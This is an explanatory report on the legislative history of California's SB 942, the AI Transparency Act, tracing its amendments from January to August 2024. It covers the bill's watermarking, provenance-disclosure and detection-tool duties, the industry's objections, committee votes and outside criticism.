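# The legislative history of SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act

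## The first versions of the bill and the Senate vote, January to May 2024

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is a state law on identifying images, video and audio made by artificial intelligence. As enacted in September 2024, it applies to each "covered provider", meaning the maker of a generative AI (GenAI) system that is open to the public in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. GenAI systems produce new text, images, video or audio resembling their training data. A covered provider must put a hidden mark of origin in the images, video and audio that its system creates, offer users the option of a visible label, and give the public a free tool that reads the hidden marks. These duties begin on 2 August 2026, according to a 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

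State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park who represents Silicon Valley, wrote SB 942. He also wrote the Delete Act, which lets consumers ask over 500 data brokers at once to delete their data. Becker told the San Mateo Daily Journal that other states have begun working on their own versions of both laws.

### Procedure and technical terms

A California bill must pass both houses of the Legislature, the Senate and the Assembly. It starts in its author's house, where the Rules Committee assigns it to one or more policy committees, which examine its substance. An appropriations committee then considers its cost to the state, and the full house votes. The other house repeats these steps. If the second house amends the bill, the first must accept the changes in a concurrence vote before the bill goes to the governor to sign or veto. CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024), a page in the news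 organisation's legislative database, holds every version of the bill, along with the staff analyses and votes. The bill's text changed six times between introduction and signature.

The debate over the bill used a few technical terms. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the camera, time and place of a photograph. A watermark is an identifying pattern in the content itself, either visible, like a logo, or imperceptible to people but readable by software. Provenance data is a broader term for any data in a file or its metadata that records where the file came from and how it has changed.

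None of these marks is secure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a June analysis of SB 942, says that screenshots, file compression and editing programs can remove a watermark fairly easily. It also describes how someone can forge a watermark by feeding a real photograph into a GenAI system, which returns the same picture with the system's watermark added, marking a real image as AI-generated.

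### The January text and the people behind it

Becker introduced SB 942 on 17 January 2024 as a single sentence. It stated the Legislature's intent to create a mechanism for consumers to easily determine whether GenAI had made an image, sound recording, video or text, but it imposed no duties. On 20 March, while the bill was still with the Rules Committee, Becker amended it to replace the sentence with a full text. The bill went to the Judiciary and Governmental Organization committees on 3 April.

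Senate staff described the bill as "author-sponsored". In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organisation that proposes it and campaigns for it, so the phrase means that SB 942 had no such organisation. Becker worked with Tom Kemp, a technology entrepreneur and the author of a book on regulating large technology companies, who was involved from the start. The blog on which Kemp published *Analysis of the California AI Transparency Act (SB 942)* (2024) also has a post introducing the Act, dated 17 January, when the bill itself did not yet have a name.

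Alan Kyle, a technology-policy writer who opposed the bill, called Kemp its "co-drafter" in the Techdirt article *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wrote in *Gov. Newsom signs California AI Transparency Act into law* (2024) that Becker had authored it "with support from" Kemp. It is unclear how much of the wording is Kemp's, and the Senate's staff analyses do not mention Kemp.

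### The text of 20 March

The March text applied to any business whose GenAI system had averaged over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users in the preceding 12 months. Each business had to build a tool that let the public upload a file or paste a link and see to what extent the business's own system had created the content. The tool did not have to detect content from other systems. The business had to offer the tool on its website, in its mobile app and through an application programming interface, which would let other software use it directly. Users had to be able to report mistakes.

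The text also set privacy limits on the tool. The provider could not reveal who had made the content, keep uploaded files longer than necessary, or collect and retain personal information about the tool's users, except the contact details of people who sent feedback.

The provider also had to mark what its system produced. A "visible disclosure" was a clear and conspicuous notice that content came from AI, placed so that the viewer could not avoid it. The metadata of the same content had to identify it as AI-generated, name the tool that made it and give the date and time. An "imperceptible disclosure" was a hidden mark that machines could detect. The Assembly renamed these the manifest disclosure and the latent disclosure in June, when it also made the visible label optional. Both kinds of mark had to be permanent or difficult to remove, "to the extent technically feasible". The duties did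 not all cover the same media:

| Duty in the March text | Image | Video | Audio alone | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disclosure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Metadata naming the tool, date and time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Imperceptible disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detection tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Senate staff did not explain why a sound recording needed a hidden mark but no label.

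GenAI companies often license their systems to other businesses, which might then remove the disclosures. The March text required a provider to forbid this by contract and to cut off a licensee's access if it had reason to believe the licensee had removed a disclosure.

The bill required providers to register with the California Department of Technology and supply a link to their detection tools. The department had to publish the names and links in a Generative AI Registry. It could issue regulations for this work and charge providers a fee limited to the cost of running the registry. The fees would go into a new Generative AI Registry Fund. At least once every two years, the department had to review the disclosure rules and recommend amendments to the Legislature as technology and standards changed. Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, by suing for $5,000 per violation, with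 each day counting as a separate violation.

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), their analysis for the bill's first hearing, that SB 942 "largely models" the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a bill in Congress by Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy. Staff of the Senate Governmental Organization Committee used the same words a week later. Neither committee compared the two bills clause by clause, so their analyses show that the federal bill was the model but not which provisions Becker took from it.

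The detection tool also resembles a commitment that seven AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. They promised to develop tools or programming interfaces to determine whether their own systems had created a piece of content, and to mark that content with an identifier of the service or model, but not necessarily of the user. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this commitment at length. It covered only audio and visual content, while the March version of the bill also covered text.

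### The industry's objections and Becker's reply

The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 16 April. Four business associations jointly opposed it: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, NetChoice and TechNet. They argued that the bill required a technology still under development. They wrote that "there isn't a program that can watermark text" and asked Becker to remove the references to text. For other media, they cited researchers at the University of Maryland who had broken all the watermarking methods then available. Cropping, resizing or taking a screenshot of an image was sometimes enough to defeat the watermark. The same researchers had also inserted fake watermarks into images, creating false positives.

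Becker replied in writing that these weaknesses were not a reason to abandon transparency. He argued that watermarks would provide "a measure of protection against harm", even though they would not prevent every abuse, and that the bill recognised that safeguards would need continual refinement. Of the bill's provisions, the two-yearly review by the Department of Technology came closest to putting this refinement into practice.

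This is a reasonable answer to removal, because the marks still identify a good deal of content if many people do not bother to strip them. It is a weaker answer to forgery, because a false mark does harm by making a real photograph look artificial. In the same analysis, the committee's staff had warned of the "liar's dividend", in which people exploit public awareness of fakes to dismiss genuine evidence. A forged watermark would help them do this, a problem Becker's reply did not address.

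The evidence on how easily watermarks break was also more mixed than the associations suggested. In an analysis on CalMatters, Governmental Organization Committee staff cited SynthID, a Google DeepMind system that uses one neural network to embed a watermark and another to find it. The system is meant to keep the mark detectable after editing. Staff added that results vary with the technology, the type of content and the changes made to it.

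The objection about text was partly mistaken. The March wording did not require a hidden watermark in text, since the imperceptible disclosure applied only to other media. Text needed a visible notice, which a provider can easily print above a chatbot's answer. But the notice also had to be permanent or difficult to remove, and anyone can delete a line of text. Kyle made this point in Techdirt's *Regulations For Generative AI Should Be Based On Reality, Not Hallucinations*, adding that a label so easy to remove might give readers a false sense of protection. The words "to the extent technically feasible" qualified the duty to make the notice permanent, which gave providers some room.

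No such words qualified the metadata requirement or the detection tool, and here the associations had the better case. Text copied from a chat window does not carry metadata with it. The tool had to recognise text that contained no hidden mark, which left two of the methods that Judiciary staff had described: searching a database of everything the system had written, or using a machine-learning model to look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. The second method had a poor record. As Kyle noted, OpenAI had withdrawn its detection tool the year before because of its low accuracy. The privacy group Oakland Privacy offered to support SB 942 only if it was amended, largely because the group distrusted such tools.

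The associations also wrote that SB 942, "in its standards for large online platforms", should distinguish content made with a platform's own AI tools from content made elsewhere, since platforms could not reliably detect the latter. But SB 942 set no standards for online platforms, and its detection tool covered only the provider's own output. The duties the associations described were in AB 3211, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that would have required large platforms to label the content they distributed.

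The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10 to 1 without amending it. Its staff had proposed a new definition of artificial intelligence, which Becker and others had agreed to, but the bill did not include it until June.

The Governmental Organization Committee took up the bill on 23 April. Its staff shared the industry's doubts about text. They wrote that images and audio can hold a subtle mark in their pixels or sound waves, but that text is hard to mark without making it less readable. They suggested that the law might instead require disclosure when someone distributes the text, or in a platform's user interface. The associations now also argued that the registry was redundant and that California should wait for federal standards, which President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the Department of Commerce to work on. The committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 1, again without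 changing it.

Kyle's first article also describes a Senate hearing, most likely one of these two. Kemp testified for the bill, held up a pack of gum and argued that if gum needs a label, so does AI. Becker called the bill a work in progress and promised to keep working with industry to "strike the right balance". Kyle expected the references to text to be removed, but they were still in the bill when the Senate passed it.

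### The suspense file and the end of the registry

On 6 May the Senate Appropriations Committee placed SB 942 on its suspense file, where it holds bills with notable costs until it decides on them together. Bills it does not release normally die. SB 313, a 2023 bill by Senator Bill Dodd that would have required state agencies to tell people when they were communicating with GenAI, had died there.

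The Department of Technology accounted for most of the projected cost of SB 942. It expected to spend about $1,591,000 in the first year and $3,015,000 a year after that, mainly on additional administrative, technical and research staff. The registration fee would offset the continuing costs, but the department needed money from the General Fund, the state's main account, to set up the programme. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to spend $359,000 in the 2024–25 fiscal year and $637,000 a year from 2025–26 on additional litigation.

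The Appropriations Committee released the bill on 16 May by 5 votes to 0, with one amendment. The amendment removed the registry, along with the duty to register, the fee, the fund and the department's power to issue regulations. The bill still required a review every two years. The committee's revised estimate no longer gave a figure for the Department of Technology. It listed the cost of the review as unknown, but possibly still significant if the department needed specialist staff. The estimate for the Department of Justice did not change.

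The Senate record contains no explanation for the amendment, and the committee's addendum contains only an instruction to strike the registry provisions. The most likely reason is cost, since the committee's task was to judge costs and the registry needed public money before any fees came in. However, removing the registry would not have saved the full multimillion-dollar amount the department estimated, because that estimate also covered the review of disclosures and detection tools. The committee may also have accepted the industry's argument that a registry was unnecessary when every provider already had to put its tool on its own website. Oakland Privacy had objected to the registry for a different reason, fearing that an official list would amount to state endorsement of unreliable tools.

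The argument that the registry was redundant did not account for the benefit of having links to the tools in one place, even though the number of tools would have stayed the same. Each tool recognises only its own provider's output, and someone who comes across a suspicious video usually does not know which company's system might have made it. In his July article for Techdirt, Kyle asked whether such a person would have to try five websites, or 15, or 50.

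The programming interface stayed in the bill and offered a partial substitute, because private developers could use it to build a service that queries several tools at once, if they chose to. Kemp made a similar argument in *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, the September signing announcement from Senator Josh Becker's office, predicting that the interfaces would create "an ecosystem of tools and technology".

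### The floor vote

The amendment of 16 May did not change the rules on text, and the four associations continued to oppose the bill. TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), which urged senators to vote no, repeated the claim that nobody could watermark text. Its opening summary of the bill still included the registry, which the committee had already removed. In the alert, the associations said they would prefer a law that relied on disclosure to consumers in the short term, while watermarking technology matured. The Assembly's June rewrite did nearly the opposite, keeping the hidden mark compulsory and letting users choose whether to include the visible label.

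The full Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting. Senator Scott Wilk cast the only vote against it, as he had in both policy committees.

*Senate Advances Groundbreaking A.I. Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, an announcement from Senator Josh Becker's office, described the bill as a requirement to label images, videos and audio, but did not mention text. The version that senators had just approved still required a visible notice on AI-written text and a tool that could recognise it. The omission may mean that Becker already intended to drop text, as Kyle had predicted, but the announcement gives no sign of a planned change. The bill went to the Assembly with the text provisions in place.

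## The Assembly policy committees rewrite the bill, June and July 2024

The Assembly sent SB 942 to two policy committees, first Privacy and Consumer Protection and then Judiciary. The Privacy Committee heard the bill on 18 June and passed it 8 to 0, with three members not voting. Its amendments were added to the bill on 20 June and replaced most of the March text. The committee's staff analysis contains the full new wording and is the main record of the reasons behind it.

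### The amendments of 20 June

The visible label, now called the "manifest disclosure", became optional for users, but providers had to offer it. The option covered audio, which had not needed a label in March. Staff did not explain why the label became optional, but they called the hidden mark "more important by far". Someone trying to deceive people will decline the label, so the bill now depended on the hidden mark to counter deliberate fakes.

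Senator Josh Becker's office did not immediately describe the change. Its announcement the day after the vote, *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, still presented both visible and hidden labels as requirements.

The hidden mark, now the "latent disclosure", became the provider's main duty. The June text merged it with the old metadata requirement and made it convey five facts:

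- the name of the provider
- the name and version number of the GenAI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- which parts of the content the system created or altered
- a unique identifier

A provider could embed these facts directly or embed a link to a permanent website that listed them. The mark had to follow widely accepted industry standards and be readable by the provider's own detection tool. Both kinds of disclosure had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The bill did not extend this exception to the five facts until August.

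The bill required a latent disclosure only in content that a provider's system had "created", while the detection tool and the optional label covered content that it had "created or altered". If someone used AI to add a weapon to a real photograph, the provider could argue that no latent disclosure was required because its system had altered the picture, not created it.

New privacy definitions divided provenance data into two categories. "Personal provenance data" contained personal information, or unique details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. "System provenance data" could not reasonably be linked to a user, and either described the type of system that made the content or gave proof of the content's authenticity. The detection tool had to show system data and withhold personal data. The bill did not state what the unique identifier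 should identify, so it was unclear which category it belonged to. If a provider numbered every image and kept a log of who made each one, the number might count as personal data, which the tool would have to hide.

AB 1791, a bill by Assemblymember Weber, used the same terms. It would have required social media platforms to strip personal provenance data from uploads and keep system provenance data. Privacy Committee staff judged AB 1791 and SB 942 broadly compatible.

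The amendments also removed "text" from the lists of media, which met the industry's main objection from the spring. However, the lists now ended with "other digital content", which staff warned could be read to include text. They suggested that Becker clarify the phrase, but it stayed in the bill until August.

The amendments also changed the definition of AI. The March text had defined it by its "human-defined objectives", whereas the new definition, which closely followed the wording that Senate Judiciary staff had proposed in April, covered any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A covered provider had been a business that "provides" a GenAI system, and was now a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" one. This placed the duties on the system's maker rather than on a company that offers someone else's system to customers. The amendments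 kept the threshold of a million monthly users but dropped the 12-month average, leaving it unclear which months count.

The rules on licensing became more precise and, in some respects, weaker. A provider no longer had to act merely because it had "reason to believe" that a licensee had removed a disclosure. It had to act only if it knew that the licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer add latent disclosures. The provider had 72 hours from discovering this to revoke the licence, and the licensee had to stop using the system. The rule would not apply to a licensee who left the system intact but removed the disclosures from finished images.

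Finally, the amendments removed the Department of Technology's biennial review, its last role under the bill. Staff did not explain the deletion, which left nobody responsible for keeping the safeguards up to date. Only the requirement to follow industry standards could still change with the technology.

### Three steps, and no named technology

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had first set out their reasoning in April, in *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), an analysis of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 3211. They argued that three steps could in theory solve the problem of fake content. GenAI providers would label all their systems' output as fake, manufacturers of cameras and other recording devices would label recordings as real, and social media platforms would display both labels prominently.

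SB 942 covered only the first step, which staff called "meaningful progress". A mark is good evidence that AI made a picture, but a picture without one may be a real photograph, may come from a system too small for the law to cover, or may have had its mark removed. With only this step in place, viewers also have to be suspicious enough to check for a mark, because platforms don't have to show them the result.

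A hypothetical in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's July analysis, posted on CalMatters, illustrates this limit. A voter sees a video of President Biden telling people not to vote in a primary, uploads it to a provider's tool and learns that AI made it. The real incident behind this example was a robocall that reached between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents in January 2024, and most people who answer a phone call have no file to upload.

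The committee deliberately did not require a particular marking technology. Its staff noted that the bill "very carefully avoids the term 'watermark'", so that a provider could use a watermark or another method. The staff also recognised that a small or low-resolution image might not have room for all five facts. A link takes up less space, and a provider could repeat it many times across an image so that it would survive if someone cropped or covered much of the picture.

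This flexibility lets providers adopt better methods without waiting for a new law. It also makes compliance harder to judge, because a court would have to decide what was technically feasible and which standards were widely accepted. The link conveys the facts only while someone keeps the website running.

### The open-source question

The developer of an open-source system publishes its code and parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can download, run and change it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the startup Stability AI released in 2022, is one example. Privacy Committee staff saw that a law could not require a permanent marking function in software that anyone can alter.

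The committees chose to protect the marks by contract. A licensee that disabled them could lose its licence, and if it kept using the system after that, public lawyers could ask a court to order it to stop and to pay the legal fees. Staff called this "a relatively light touch" and suggested that other AI bills might copy it.

The approach can work when the licensee is an identifiable company that builds a product on someone else's model. Such a company has signed a contract, needs continued access or support, and has a reputation and assets to protect. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also cut off access directly.

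It works much less well for a model that anyone can download. The provider usually cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers, so it will rarely "know" that someone has disabled the marks. Revoking the licence ends legal permission to use the model, but the copy still works. The user may be anonymous or abroad, and may already have passed the altered version to others who never dealt with the provider. Staff wrote that software "cannot be destroyed or contained". It is also hard to tell whether a downloadable model has a million monthly users, so its maker might not be a covered provider.

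The people most likely to remove the marks are also the least likely to comply with a licence. Privacy Committee staff wrote in a 2026 analysis that people had used open-source models to build "nudification" websites and apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into realistic nude images. Such sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to a court complaint that staff cited. The contract rule lets a cooperative provider act against known offenders, but it does little to stop unmarked systems from circulating.

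AB 3211 was stricter. Its April version prohibited anyone from distributing an open-source GenAI system if users could remove its watermarking function. Since users can edit any open-source code, this might have effectively banned open-source image generators. By June, AB 3211 instead barred hosting platforms from offering systems that did not add watermarks. That rule would at least have applied to a known company when people downloaded a system, though not to copies they shared elsewhere.

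### Oakland Privacy and the reliability of detection tools

Oakland Privacy distrusted detection tools, noting that Content at Scale, a well-known AI detector, had judged parts of the United States Constitution likely to be AI-generated. Such detectors look for predictable wording, repetition and uniform sentence length, which are also features of poor human writing. The group expected them to flag writing by non-native English speakers especially often, and considered them too inaccurate to serve as evidence of anything.

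Privacy Committee staff agreed that general detectors often fail, but replied that SB 942 did not require one. A provider only had to recognise its own system's output, and it knew exactly which mark to look for. Staff added that Oakland Privacy's examples mostly concerned text, which the amendments were removing from the bill. Their reply is strong on false accusations, because a tool that checks for a specific hidden mark does not rely on writing style and is unlikely to attribute a person's work to AI unless someone has forged the mark.

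Staff also suggested, too optimistically, that an online provider could keep a record of everything its system produced, perhaps as cryptographic hashes, and "quickly and easily" check uploads against it. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it protects privacy because nobody can rebuild the picture from the code. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so the method fails once someone crops, compresses or screenshots the image. AB 3211 dealt with this problem by requiring "digital fingerprints", which can also match similar files.

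By July, the Assembly Judiciary Committee had listed Oakland Privacy as a supporter of SB 942. In a letter that Assembly staff quoted in August, the group wrote that the bill's lack of technical detail "may even be desirable", since no marking method is perfect and all may change.

### The industry's case for a federal standard

The four business associations that had opposed the bill in the Senate wrote to the chairs of both Assembly committees on 11 June. In TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), they expanded on their argument that California should wait for federal standards. President Biden's executive order had asked the Department of Commerce to identify existing methods for tracing and labelling AI content and look at how to develop "science-backed" standards. Companies could then follow the same rules nationwide.

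The letter still described the abolished registry. The associations had previously written that watermarking text was impossible, but now wrote that the technology was "still in its infancy". The letter did not mention Google's announcement in May that its SynthID system could mark AI-generated text.

The argument for uniformity has some merit, because a GenAI company usually offers the same system in every state, and conflicting rules on marks would be costly. But the part of the executive order that the associations quoted did not require any company to mark its output, so waiting would have meant relying on voluntary action for an unknown period. SB 942 also left room for a common standard, since it did not specify a technology and required providers to follow accepted industry practice. Privacy Committee staff quoted the argument but did not answer it, and the associations remained opposed.

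### AB 3211, the more prescriptive bill

On the day of SB 942's Privacy Committee hearing, AB 3211 was before a committee of the other house. The Assembly had passed it by 62 votes to 0. Privacy Committee staff wrote that the two bills overlapped "nearly entirely", but that SB 942 set a minimum for providers to build on, while AB 3211 prescribed far more of the detail. The version of AB 3211 described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) covered all three steps:

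| Subject | SB 942, 20 June | AB 3211, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Any suitable method | A watermark as hard to remove as possible |
| AI-generated text | Removed from the lists of media | Included |
| Expert attempts to break the marks | Not required | Before each new system's release, then yearly |
| Cameras and recorders | No duties | Must offer users a watermark |
| Large online platforms | No duties | Must label content and look for unmarked AI content |
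| Audited risk reports | Not required | Yearly, from providers and platforms |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, with each day separate | Up to $1 million or 5% of yearly global revenue, whichever is greater |

Senate Judiciary Committee staff called AB 3211's penalties "extremely excessive". Wicks agreed to limit them to $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 if the conduct was intentional or grossly negligent, and to delay all of the bill's duties until 1 July 2026. Oakland Privacy opposed AB 3211 as too broad and asked for more technology-neutral language, which SB 942 already had.

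On 31 August, the last day of the session, the Senate moved AB 3211 to the inactive file at the request of Senator Gonzalez. CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) lists the bill as failed but gives no reason. In 2025, Wicks introduced another bill on cameras and online platforms, AB 853, which became law.

### Enforcement and the amendments of 3 July

The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 942 on 2 July and passed it 9 to 1. Assemblymember Joe Patterson voted against it, and two members did not vote. The committee's amendments, which entered the bill the next day, dealt only with enforcement.

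Under the June text, only the Attorney General could sue a provider, but district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys could also sue a licensee who kept using a system after losing the licence. After discussions with the committee, Becker agreed that it would be "prudent" to let local public prosecutors enforce the whole bill.

Under the 3 July text, the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue a provider. The amendments removed district attorneys, the counties' criminal prosecutors, from the list of those who could sue licensees, so the same three offices could now sue both providers and licensees. Staff said the changes were for consistency but did not explain the choice to remove district attorneys. Private citizens could not sue under either version.

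A plaintiff who won against a provider could now also recover reasonable legal costs and fees. This makes a case more affordable for a city or county with a small legal budget. A provider that wins has no matching right to recover its fees.

The penalty stayed at $5,000 per violation per day. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled the marks, and revoked the licence 30 days after the 72-hour deadline, would owe 30 × $5,000, or $150,000. A single violation lasting a year would cost $1,825,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

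The bill left unclear whether each unmarked image was a separate violation. If so, 1,000 unmarked images in one day would lead to $5 million in penalties. Assembly Appropriations staff later described the penalty as $5,000 for each day of noncompliance, which suggests that images would not be counted separately. Licensees faced no fixed penalty, only a court order to stop and the plaintiff's legal fees.

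Assembly staff left the July changes out of their later summaries. In their August floor analyses, they still wrote that only the Attorney General may sue a provider and included district attorneys among those who may sue a licensee. The Senate's analyses that month correctly list the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel. Courts are bound by the bill's wording, so the errors did not take away the local lawyers' power to sue.

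## The August amendments, the final votes and the signature

When SB 942 reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August, four business associations still opposed it and it specified no start date. By the end of the month, the Assembly had amended the bill twice more, the associations had dropped their opposition and both houses had approved the final version.

### The Appropriations Committee

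The committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 7 August and released it on 15 August by 11 votes to 0, with four members not voting. Buffy Wicks, who authored AB 3211, chaired the committee.

Since June, the bill had required no regular work from any state agency, so the remaining costs would come from lawsuits. In an analysis on CalMatters, committee staff estimated that the Department of Justice might have more than $150,000 a year in extra costs if the Attorney General sued providers, and probably none otherwise. A courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run, so a case that took 40 hours of court time would cost about $40,000.

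In the spring, the department had given the Senate a higher and firmer estimate of $637,000 a year. The department assumed that litigation would increase, whereas Assembly staff treated each lawsuit as optional, so by their reasoning the state's costs would rise with enforcement.

### The amendments of 19 August

The amendments were added to the bill on 19 August. The committee's staff had analysed the July text, so their analysis does not explain the changes. The later floor analyses describe the new wording but rarely give reasons for it.

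The amendments settled whether the bill covered text by removing "other digital content" from the lists of media, leaving only images, video, audio and combinations of them. The definition of a GenAI system still mentioned text, so the maker of a popular chatbot could be a covered provider, but the chatbot's written answers needed no mark.

The amendments also removed the duty to show which parts of a file were AI-made. The June text had required this twice, as one of the five facts in the latent disclosure and as a function of the detection tool. Without it, someone who checks a doctored photograph may learn that AI altered it, but not whether AI added a weapon or only brightened the sky. The requirement may have been hard to meet, because some AI editing tools redraw the whole picture even for a small change.

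The August amendments still did not require a latent disclosure in altered content, an omission that dated from June. Many providers will probably mark altered content anyway, since a tool that reads hidden marks cannot recognise an edited photograph that has no such mark.

The latent disclosure now had to convey the remaining four facts only "to the extent that it is technically feasible". A provider could leave out a fact if, for example, a very small image had no room for it or for a link. The provider still had to include the mark itself, make it readable by the provider's tool and keep it consistent with industry standards.

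Several smaller changes affected the detection tool:

- The tool had to be available "at no cost to the user" instead of "freely available", which could have meant available without restrictions.
- The tool still had to be open to the public, but no longer had to be on the provider's own website and mobile app.
- A provider had to use only "relevant" feedback when trying to improve the tool.
- The tool had to show any system data "related to" a file's authenticity, where the earlier definition had referred to "proof" of authenticity. The new wording is more accurate, since people can forge marks.

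The change to the tool's location weakened the earlier argument that a state registry was redundant because every provider's tool would be on its own website. The bill now provided for neither an official list of the tools nor a predictable place to find them.

Finally, the amendments set an operative date of 1 January 2026. Without one, the duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, when most California laws passed in 2024 took effect. Alan Kyle had complained in Techdirt in July that companies would have only four months to develop an unproven technology. The new date gave them just over 15 months from the governor's signature.

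### The floor amendments of 23 August

Four days later, the Assembly amended the bill again on the floor, after its committees had finished their work. There were five main changes.

A provider now had to "make available" a detection tool rather than "create and make available" one, so it could buy a tool or use one that another company had built. This helps smaller companies. It may also help the public, because a person with a suspicious video would have fewer websites to try if several providers adopted the same tool.

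A provider could also set "reasonable limitations" on the tool's use if its GenAI system's security or integrity faced "demonstrable risks". Staff did not describe these risks, but a well-known one is that someone with unlimited access to a detector can keep altering an image slightly and retesting it until the detector no longer finds the mark. A daily limit on uploads would slow this down, but it could also obstruct a newsroom or an outside developer with thousands of files to check. The provision's effect therefore depends largely on how strictly courts read "reasonable" and "demonstrable".

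The standard for the four facts changed from "technically feasible" to "technically feasible and reasonable". The earlier wording might have required a provider to include a fact whenever possible, even at great expense. Under the new wording, a provider can argue that the cost or inconvenience is out of proportion to the benefit. The Act does not define "reasonable". The Assembly did not add the word to the rule that marks be extraordinarily difficult to remove, so technical feasibility is the only limit there.

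The deadline for a provider to revoke the licence of someone who had disabled the marks was extended from 72 to 96 hours after the provider discovers the problem.

The last change exempted products and services, including websites and apps, that offer "exclusively non-user-generated" games, television, films, streaming or interactive experiences. It was the only August change for which Assembly staff gave a specific reason. They wrote that the bill might have inadvertently covered harmless uses of GenAI in "tightly constrained environments", such as creating players' avatars in a video game that doesn't otherwise involve GenAI.

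The wording does not fit this example well, because an avatar that a player designs with an AI tool is arguably user-generated, and the game may then fall outside an exemption for "exclusively" non-user-generated experiences. A court could use the staff's explanation to read the exemption more broadly. The exemption applies to products, not companies, so a games company that runs a popular public image generator would still have to mark the generator's output.

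### How the opposition ended

The Assembly's floor analyses list the four industry associations as opposed unless amended, but the Senate's analysis of 28 August lists no opponents. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking website, dates the last Assembly analysis to 26 August, only two days earlier.

The difference arose because TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and NetChoice told Becker in a letter of 24 August that they were moving from opposition to neutral. The Assembly's final analysis was therefore out of date. The Senate's entry of "None received" was correct on the day of the vote, but it leaves out months of earlier organised opposition. CalMatters still lists all four associations as opposed to the bill.

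The associations did not endorse the bill. They wrote that its ambitious standards would require "significant investment and in some cases innovation". But they said the amendments and the delayed start eased their concerns about technical feasibility and unintended effects on the "integrity" of AI systems.

How far the associations shaped the August text can only be inferred, and the evidence is strongest for the feasibility wording. The Assembly analyses quote the associations as saying they had supplied amendments "building in a technical feasibility standard". Such a standard for the four facts appeared on 19 August and became more lenient on 23 August, and the letter followed a day later. The analyses don't include the associations' draft amendments, so it is unclear whether the Assembly used their wording.

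The clause on access to the detection tool probably also addressed an industry concern, since both it and the letter refer to the integrity of AI systems. The letter cites the delayed start as a reason for the change of position, but does not say that the associations had asked for it. No similar evidence links the associations to the 96-hour deadline or the permission to use another company's tool, although both made compliance easier. Staff gave a separate reason for the entertainment exemption and did not say who had proposed it.

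The associations also gave up some demands. In June they had wanted California to wait for federal standards, but the legislature passed the final bill without waiting for them.

### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 942 on 28 August by 73 votes to 0, with six members not voting. Assemblymember Ash Kalra, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, presented it on the floor. Joe Patterson, who had cast the only vote against the bill in that committee, now voted for it. So did Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover, Kate Sanchez and Tri Ta, who had not voted on it in committee. The industry had dropped its opposition, which may explain these changes.

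The Senate concurred in the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 35 votes to 2, with three senators not voting. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), a table of the bill's roll calls, lists the totals but not the names of the two opponents. Its status line gives an earlier count of 34 to 2.

The Senate's analysis for this vote contained some outdated material. It repeated the estimated cost of a review that the Department of Technology would have conducted every two years, though the Assembly had deleted that review from the bill in June. It also quoted a letter in which the Transparency Coalition, a supporter, described the bill as covering text.

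### Techdirt's criticism

The technology news site Techdirt continued to criticise the bill after the associations became neutral. In a July article, written before the August amendments, Kyle argued that SB 942 would do little about the abuses its supporters cited. The phrase "nerd harder" in the article's title mocks lawmakers who expect engineers to solve any problem by trying harder.

Kyle discussed three examples from the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis: the New Hampshire robocall, a finance worker in Hong Kong who transferred $25 million to thieves after a video call with AI-generated colleagues, and California high school students who made fake nude images of their classmates. Kyle argued that people cannot easily upload a live call to a detection tool, and that criminals will decline the optional label. In the school case, proving that the images are fake does not undo the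 harm.

These points are largely right about prevention. None of the bill's duties would have stopped the Hong Kong worker from making the transfer during the call. The bill is more useful afterwards, when an investigator or journalist has a recording. Kyle conceded that a hidden mark might help find the perpetrator when there is no other evidence. Even then, the detection tool shows only which company's system made the file, and investigators would need that company's records to identify the user.

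Kyle also objected that the bill required detection tools without ensuring that they worked. The August amendments gave companies more time and allowed them to use someone else's tool, but set no minimum accuracy and required no independent tests. A provider would break the law if its tool could not read the provider's own marks, but the Act does not say how often a tool may miss a mark in a cropped or compressed image.

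Kyle's concern about start-ups was less convincing. The article said at least 1,500 GenAI start-ups were poised for growth. But the bill applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, and Kyle did not estimate how many start-ups had that many.

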